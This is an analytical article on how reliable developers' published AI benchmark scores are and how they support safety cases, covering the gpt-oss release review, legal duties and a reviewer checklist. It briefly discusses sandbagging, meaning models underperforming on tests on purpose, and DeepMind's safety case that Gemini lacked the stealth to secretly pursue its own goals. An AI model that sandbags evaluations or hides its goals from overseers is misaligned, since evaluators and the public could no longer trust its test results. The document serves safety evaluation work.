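Published failures can show how claims fail but not how often, because someone who repeats a test and gets the expected score often has nothing to publish. The total number of claims checked is therefore unknown. Ten documented failures would mean a failure rate of 50% if people had checked 20 claims, but 0.5% if they had checked 2,000.

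Developers' choice of what to report also weakens rankings. Lin and Lin simulated this by hiding about three quarters of the scores in a nearly complete table of old models' results. When they hid scores at random, the ranking based on the remaining scores had a correlation of 0.17 with the models' order on other tasks. When they made high scores more likely to stay visible, the correlation fell to 0.11. Both correlations are low, and the models came from only three families, so the size of the drop may not apply to current releases.

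### The spread behind the five-point average

SPAR's average gap of +5.0 points has a 95% interval from 3.51 to 6.55. Half the width of that interval is 1.52 points, and dividing by 1.96 gives a standard error of about 0.776. For independent pairs, the standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of pairs, so

standard deviation ≈ 0.776 × √194 ≈ 10.8 points.

The standard deviation of the gaps for individual scores is therefore about twice the average gap. If the gaps followed a normal distribution, about two thirds would be between −6 and +16 points, and about 32% of developers' scores would be at or below the independent score.

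Subtracting five points from every published score corrects the average but does little to improve the estimate for any single claim. It reduces the typical error (the root mean square) by only 9%, from √(5.0² + 10.8²) ≈ 11.9 points to 10.8. Some of the remaining error is random variation in the two measurements and would persist even if we knew how honest the developer was.

The calculation is rough, partly because many pairs probably share a model or a benchmark and so aren't independent. If the method behind SPAR's interval ignored this, the standard deviation of 10.8 is about right. If the method allowed for it, the 194 pairs might carry only as much information as 97 independent ones. The standard deviation would then be about 7.6, and about a quarter of developers' scores would be at or below the independent score.

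Second, large positive gaps skew the distribution. For example, 80% of gaps might be centred on +1 with a standard deviation of 3, and the other 20% on +21 with a standard deviation of 15. The overall average would still be 5.0 and the standard deviation about 10.8. About 31% of developers' scores would be at or below the independent score, almost the same as before. But 73% would be within five points of it, compared with 32% under the normal distribution. SPAR's average and interval are consistent with both distributions, so we can't tell from them whether most claims are slightly wrong or a few are badly wrong. Counting the pairs that agree within a fixed tolerance would distinguish these cases.

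### Adjusting a new score

A reader with a new model card can still make a rough forecast of what an independent tester would get. The adjustment should depend on how the developer tested the model:

- **A plain question test with full settings.** Subtract 1 point and allow 3 either way. Epoch's seven gaps averaged 1.1 points with a standard deviation of 1.0, but seven well-known models are too few to justify a narrower range.
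- **A common benchmark with missing or unusual settings.** Subtract 5 points and allow 11 either way, which would cover about two thirds of cases under the normal approximation.
- **An agentic test, an in-house test, or a safety or truthfulness score from a judge.** Make no numerical adjustment, because there are too few matched pairs. Treat the score as a result for the developer's own set-up until someone repeats it.

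Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, reports 72% on a popular benchmark of short coding tasks but doesn't name the harness. Subtracting 5 points gives 67%, and allowing 11 points either way gives a range of 56% to 78%. If a rival has an independent score of 70%, Heron's apparent two-point lead is almost no evidence that it is better. If the developer had instead reported 72% on GPQA-Diamond with full settings, the range would have been 68% to 74%.

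These ranges assume that both tests worked. In one experiment in *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), three compatible set-ups gave scores within 2 points of each other, but including an incompatible prompt template and scoring method widened the spread to 56.1 points. Because the effect varies by model, no standard correction can deal with such a mismatch, and a checker has to find the fault and discard the bad score. Switching between two scoring methods changed a Qwen model's score by 56 points, Llama-3.1-8B's by 12.6 and Mistral-7B's by only 1.6.

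The rule also fails near 100%, where a score has little room to rise. Readers shouldn't apply it separately to two models that one developer ran through the same harness, because some of the error affects both scores and cancels out in the comparison. If the developer copied the rival's score from elsewhere, each score needs its own range.

### Two cases that answer different questions

The best evidence that developers' scores are broadly accurate comes from simple question-and-answer tests. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that developers' GPQA-Diamond scores match those from independent runs, even though testers' set-ups differ. CAISI also reproduced the published GPQA-Diamond scores of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, two open models that Epoch's comparison didn't include.

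People who argue that published scores mislead mostly cite problems that can occur even when the score is exactly right, such as a leaderboard place earned by an unreleased model, an improvement over a baseline that was too low, or benchmarks that suited the developer. Both sides can cite DeepSeek V4 Pro, because its GPQA-Diamond score held up but CAISI still placed it eight months behind the American frontier.

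Mixing up the two questions can produce unsupported figures. Live in the Future divides CAISI's estimate of an eight-month lag by the two months that DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks seemed to show, and concludes that self-reported benchmarks inflate Chinese models' apparent parity by a factor of four. But the two lags come from different sets of tests, so the ratio mostly reflects the choice of tests rather than false scores. DeepSeek's own estimate of the lag was three to six months, which would give a ratio between 1.3 and 2.7. One release also can't establish a general ratio for self-reported benchmarks.

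The two sides disagree about scores on tests that are hard to run, such as SWE-bench Verified, where CAISI's score for V4 Pro was well below DeepSeek's. One side can attribute the gap to the developer's set-up and the other to the tester's. To settle the dispute, someone would have to draw a random sample of claims about agentic tests, rather than rerun GPQA-Diamond, and run each model twice, once with the developer's harness and once with a standard one.

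## Using published scores in a safety argument

A forecast of the score an independent tester would get is often enough to choose between two similar models. Deciding whether to release a model or let the public use it also requires an argument from that score to a conclusion about safety, because the decision depends on harm, which benchmarks don't measure directly.

Engineers call a written argument of this kind a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to Britain's nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: an argument, the evidence for it, an objective and a scope. The objective has to be an outcome, so a developer hasn't made a safety case if it shows only that it used the best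 available tests.

### From a claim down to a score

Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, wrote a model argument that an AI system is too weak at hacking to be dangerous. In simplified form, it runs from a broad claim down to a test result:

1. Releasing the model poses no unacceptable risk of cyberattacks.
2. The model can't raise an untrained person to the level of a beginner in cybersecurity when attacking critical infrastructure.
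3. The model can't solve hacking challenges that stand in for such attacks.
4. The model scored no higher than a beginner on those challenges.

Each step from a low score to a claim of safety needs a reason. A low score shows that the model lacks an ability only if the testers got its best work out of it. Lacking the ability to solve the test challenges matters only if they resemble real attacks. Ruling out one kind of attack helps only if the developer has also listed the other serious kinds and ruled them out.

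Goemans and colleagues call doubts that could undermine the argument "defeaters". For example, testers under commercial pressure might choose tasks that the model does badly. Governments may also keep some attack methods secret, so a developer wouldn't know to test for them.

The template relies on watching for unforeseen kinds of attack and taking the model offline if they appear. Goemans and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for open models, because people can keep and share copies. Feakins and colleagues also object that this part of the template omits the reasoning that should connect its evidence to its claim.

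A developer can argue that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous skill (an inability argument), because safeguards will contain it, or because it will behave well even though it could do harm. The safeguards argument mostly doesn't work for open weights, since anyone who downloads them can leave the safeguards off.

### Five links, with invented probabilities

Suppose a charity wants to use Heron, the hypothetical open model, for a public helpline about medicines. Heron's developer reports that the model gives harmful answers to 4% of harmful requests, and the charity argues that the rate on its helpline will be about as low. This argument depends on five things being true. The probabilities in this example are invented.

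| Link | What has to be true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct number | Someone else running the test would also get about 4% | 95% |
| Same model | The charity's files, prompt and settings match the tested ones | 98% |
| Clean test | Heron didn't learn to refuse these particular requests in training | 90% |
| Valid measure | The requests and the judge capture what would harm callers | 80% |
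| Same conditions in use | Callers ask for harmful things in similar ways | 85% |

If the doubts are independent, the probability that every link holds is

0.95 × 0.98 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.85 ≈ 0.57.

The charity should therefore have 57% confidence in its argument, even though each link seemed at least 80% likely to hold. This is not the same as a 57% probability that Heron is safe, because Heron could behave well on the helpline even if a link fails. In that case, the published score would no longer be a good reason to think Heron is safe.

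The calculation also shows which checks are worth doing. Repeating the developer's test might raise confidence in the number from 95% to 99%, which would lift the total only to 59%. Having pharmacists write realistic requests and grade the answers might raise confidence in the measure from 80% to 95%, which would lift the total to 68%.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, did a similar calculation for a small part of the hacking template. That part had seven components, and each needed a probability of about 99.3% for the whole part to reach 95%. They doubt that anyone could be that sure of claims about how people and organisations will act.

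Independence is a strong assumption. A rushed developer might make mistakes in several places, so that the doubts tend to come true together. A simple lower limit holds however the doubts are related. It subtracts all of them from 100%:

100 − (5 + 2 + 10 + 20 + 15) = 48%.

Barrett and colleagues incorrectly describe this limit as relying on independence too. The upper limit is 80%, the probability of the weakest link, which applies if the smaller doubts come true only when the largest one does. So the charity's confidence could be anywhere from 48% to 80%, and in a chain like this one, it is higher when the doubts overlap.

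Overlap does harm when one piece of evidence is supposed to back up another. Suppose the charity runs two safety tests, each with a 20% chance of missing a serious problem. If the tests are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. But suppose they share a judge, and there is a 10% chance that the judge is too lenient for either test to find the problem. Each test then needs only an 11.1% chance of missing it for other reasons to reach the same 20%, and the probability that both miss it is

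0.10 + 0.90 × 0.111² ≈ 0.11.

The second test is worth much less than it seemed. If both tests always miss the same problems, it is worth nothing.

These calculations are better for finding the weak claims in an argument than for producing an overall figure to present to a board. Adding another necessary claim lowers that figure unless the claim is certain, so a thorough argument can look worse than a careless one.

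### Which way an error points

An overstated score can make a safety argument either weaker or more cautious, depending on the argument.

| Score used in the argument | If the score is too high | If the score is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, to show that a model is too weak to be dangerous | The argument is more cautious | A dangerous model may pass |
| Refusal or truthfulness, to show that a model behaves well | A badly behaved model may pass | The argument is more cautious |

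Suppose a developer will release a model only if it scores below 50% on a test of dangerous skills, and the model scores 45%. An error in that score does no harm if the true level is 40%, but if the true level is 55%, the developer has released a model it meant to hold back.

Developers' scores on common benchmarks average about five points above independent ones. Someone buying a model should therefore expect a lower score than the published one, but someone reviewing an argument that a model lacks a dangerous ability shouldn't subtract five points, because that would make the model look even less dangerous. The average also comes mostly from tests on which a high score helps to sell the model. On a test of dangerous skills, a low score makes it easier to justify release, so the developer has an incentive to report a low one.

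Leaked questions have a similar effect. A model that has memorised the answers to a hacking test will score higher than its skill warrants, so if even the inflated score is low, the argument that the model is incapable of dangerous hacking is stronger. But when a model has memorised which test requests to refuse, its score will overstate how reliably it refuses other harmful requests.

Some arguments for open releases compare the new model with models that people can already download. In these arguments, overstating the older models' scores is the dangerous error, because it makes the new model look like a smaller advance than it is.

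Capability scores can be too low because the tester gives the model too few tools or too little room to reason, or uses a faulty host like those that lowered gpt-oss-120b's mathematics scores. In a test of dangerous skills, such problems could make a capable model look harmless. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues thought this very unlikely for 2024 models. They recommend training the model on examples of successful work to bring out hidden ability, but note that an attacker such as a government might have better examples.

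Refusals can completely hide a model's ability, so a score of 0% doesn't show that the model lacks it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI gave gpt-oss long questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer. After they trained it not to refuse and improved its biology skills, it scored above the expert baseline of about 20%.

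### OpenAI's argument for releasing gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and a smaller version in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) contains three main claims about severe risks:

- The released model doesn't reach OpenAI's "High" level of capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement. In biology, "High" means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat.
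- An attacker who retrained the model still couldn't bring it to that level in biology and chemistry or in hacking.
- Releasing the model wouldn't significantly advance what open models can do in biology.

The claim about retraining is the most valuable, because refusal rates describe only the model as released. To test it, Wallace and colleagues rewarded their own model for complying with unsafe requests, then trained one version on biology with access to a web browser and another on 264 hacking challenges. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch.

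The retrained biology model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", so it concluded that gpt-oss was also below "High".

But o3 wasn't far below expert level. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, notes that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. It fell short only on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. The conclusion that o3 was below expert level therefore depended largely on one test, and on where OpenAI set the expert baseline. On a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, every model beat the 63% scored by a strong individual expert, but none beat the 80% that experts scored when their most common answers were used. A reader could call the same scores above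 or below expert level, depending on which baseline they used.

METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore check the scores against published baselines but not against those thresholds.

### What the outside reviewers did

OpenAI asked METR, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve METR's account. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and it didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the weights.

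METR's review still improved the evidence. An earlier version of ProtocolQA had overestimated models' performance, so OpenAI fixed it and reran every model. OpenAI also added training data on handling faulty laboratory procedures, an important skill in the assessment. METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, though METR's own table adds up to eight. METR counts five of its six urgent recommendations as done and considers the criteria for "High" only partly addressed.

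SecureBio tested the model as well as the method, but OpenAI summarises the results differently in two documents. Wallace and colleagues write that the retrained model performed about as well as o3 on four SecureBio tests. OpenAI writes in the model card that the model remained below o3 "in overall reliability and depth". Both statements could be true, since the card also covers longer tasks and manual testing. But if o3's performance is the highest acceptable level, a model that performs about as well is less reassuring than one that remains below it.

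The evidence on hacking is more reassuring. Without help, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of five simulated network attacks, and extra training produced little improvement. The documents conflict on whether any model succeeded with hints. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used fairly simple agent software and had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, so a skilled attacker might have got more out of the model.

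OpenAI compared gpt-oss with other open models but retrained only gpt-oss. That probably understated what attackers could do with the other models and so made gpt-oss look like a bigger step, which is a cautious error. OpenAI found that another open model was at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests, but both versions of gpt-oss did clearly better than the other open models on a new test of laboratory errors.

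Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that even a sound comparison has a limit. If every developer shows only that its model is slightly better than the last one, a series of small steps could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking like the cause.

### What later tests found

Later independent tests support some of OpenAI's ordinary scores. OpenAI reported 92.5% on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest without tools, and Artificial Analysis got 93.3% on the best hosts. OpenAI reported 80.0% at medium reasoning effort, and Microsoft's service got the same score while a fault kept it at that setting.

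The model card also discloses a weakness. On SimpleQA, gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of questions correctly and 78.2% wrongly, so when it didn't get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 94% of the time instead of declining to answer. User reports that thezvi collected in *OpenAI's GPT-OSS Is Already Old News* also describe a model that reasons well but knows very little about the world. These reports aren't a controlled test, but they agree with OpenAI's numbers.

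None of this checks the central claim about malicious retraining. To check it, someone outside OpenAI would have to retrain the model with skill and money comparable to OpenAI's, then test the retrained model against a published threshold.

### How much weight a score can bear

People who work on evaluation disagree about what a published score can contribute to a safety argument. A moderate view is that scores are usable with a margin for error. Ulurmak and Kurban conclude that benchmark scores remain useful evidence if readers consider contamination, test conditions and whether the test measures the right thing. Goemans and colleagues suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for improvements that testers missed.

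A margin works when the size of the error is roughly known, but many published scores don't come with the information needed to set one. Ulurmak and Kurban cite a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. A margin also doesn't help when a test measures the wrong thing. Adding ten points to the 0% that gpt-oss scored on biological threats would still have left it at half the expert baseline.

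Others would count only independent results in decisions about safety, because a developer that writes its own safety argument wants to release the model and can choose the tests, the settings and the threshold.

The strongest reason to count a developer's own results is that the developer may be the only party able to find the worst case. OpenAI attacked gpt-oss with the training system it uses for its own reasoning models, which few outsiders could match. An independent group with a small budget would probably have got lower scores on dangerous skills and reached a more reassuring conclusion. Excluding OpenAI's results would have meant losing the more cautious evidence. Outsiders could instead set the threshold in advance and watch the developer run the tests, though this still requires some trust.

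Many people in safety engineering raise a more radical objection, that tests of behaviour can't support such claims by themselves. Feakins and colleagues compare AI models with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of careful decisions throughout their design, not because they didn't crash in tests.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes how six reviewers spent about four person-months assessing Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued that a model would need both top human-level stealth and an awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests showed Gemini had neither. The reviewers found moderate support for the claim that Gemini did badly on DeepMind's stealth tasks, but only weak support for the claim that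 it lacked such stealth in real use.

They also doubted that severe harm requires stealth. In 2024, one faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers without anyone hiding anything. This is a good objection to DeepMind's reasoning, and no improvement in the test scores would resolve it.

Tests can still settle some cases, because a model that fails easy tasks after a serious attempt to bring out its abilities is unlikely to manage much harder ones, however it was designed. Evidence about design can also be a poor guide to what a model can do. OpenAI had filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved some of its biology datasets, but Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on its biology scores. The engineers are probably right that scores need support from other evidence when a release is high-stakes, but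 a weak model doesn't need a full aircraft-style safety case.

Chae and colleagues argue separately that a model card is insufficient for open weights even if its scores are right. A card gives information but doesn't forbid anything or make anyone responsible. They want developers to add a standard acceptable-use policy and a licence that makes it binding. Only 21.2% of the 500 popular models they examined had such a policy, and 61.4% used permissive open-source licences, which they argue leave little room for restrictions. OpenAI's release has this problem because it combines a usage policy with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

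An obvious objection is that a licence won't stop someone planning a biological attack. Chae and colleagues accept that enforcement is difficult and that developers may report selectively. They suggest that hosting sites could remove models linked to repeated misuse. Their proposal seems more useful for companies that want to act responsibly and need to know who trained a model, on what data, and with whose outputs.

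### What the law requires

As of December 2026, the main laws on powerful AI models mostly require disclosure. The descriptions below of duties in New York and California come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), and those for Illinois from *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

| Law | Status | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
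| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect at the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Has applied since August 2025 | Give documentation to companies that build on the model |

Publishing a model's weights doesn't by itself exempt the model from the American laws. Chae and colleagues explain that California's law mainly covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, whether or not their weights are public. New York's duties apply to large frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and the Illinois audits also apply to large frontier developers. A small company's open model may therefore fall outside all three laws.

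The EU generally exempts developers who release a model under a free and open-source licence from the duty to document it for companies that build on it. The exemption doesn't apply if the model poses "systemic risk", which the law presumes if training used more than 10^25 operations. Developers can meet the documentation duty by following the EU's code of practice, which includes a standard form. A licence that forbids dangerous uses might not count as free and open-source, so a developer who adopted the licence that Chae and colleagues recommend could lose the exemption.

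gpt-oss-120b probably falls below both thresholds. OpenAI reports 2.1 million hours of training on Nvidia H100 chips, which can do about 10^15 operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Even at full speed the whole time, that comes to

2.1 million × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 7.6 × 10^24 operations.

A developer can therefore consider a model important enough to test whether it could help with biological weapons, even though the model is too small to trigger the rules. The Illinois audits may eventually bring more outside scrutiny, but auditors won't necessarily repeat a developer's tests.

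### A checklist for reviewers

Several of these steps come from the review of DeepMind's argument, and the rest from the failures described above.

1. **Write down the decision and the harm.** DeepMind didn't define "severe harm", so its reviewers had to choose their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion from a single incident.
2. **List the dangers and weak points before reading the developer's list.** Otherwise it is easy to overlook whatever the developer overlooked.
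3. **Identify the system.** Record the exact files, prompt, tools and filters. For open weights, assume that users can remove the filters and retrain the model.
4. **Mark the dangerous direction of error for every score.** Look for hidden ability in an inability argument, and for familiar test requests or a lenient judge in an argument from good behaviour.
5. **Ask for the threshold and the date when the developer set it.** If the developer won't share it, treat the verdict as the developer's opinion.
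6. **Check how hard the testers tried.** Ask how many refusals counted as failures, what tools and how many attempts the model had, and how much the developer spent on retraining it.
7. **Go through all five links.** Don't let a well-confirmed number stand in for evidence that the test is clean, valid and close to real use.
8. **Look for shared faults.** Two tests with the same judge, host or source of questions may amount to little more than one.
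9. **Find out what the outside reviewers were allowed to do.** Reviewing a method, running a test and judging a release are different jobs.
10. **Ask what would make the argument out of date.** Better agent software or cheaper retraining can make an open model more dangerous after its release, when the developer can no longer withdraw it.
11. **Name the doubts that remain and the person who accepts them.** If nobody will accept them, the argument isn't ready to support a release.
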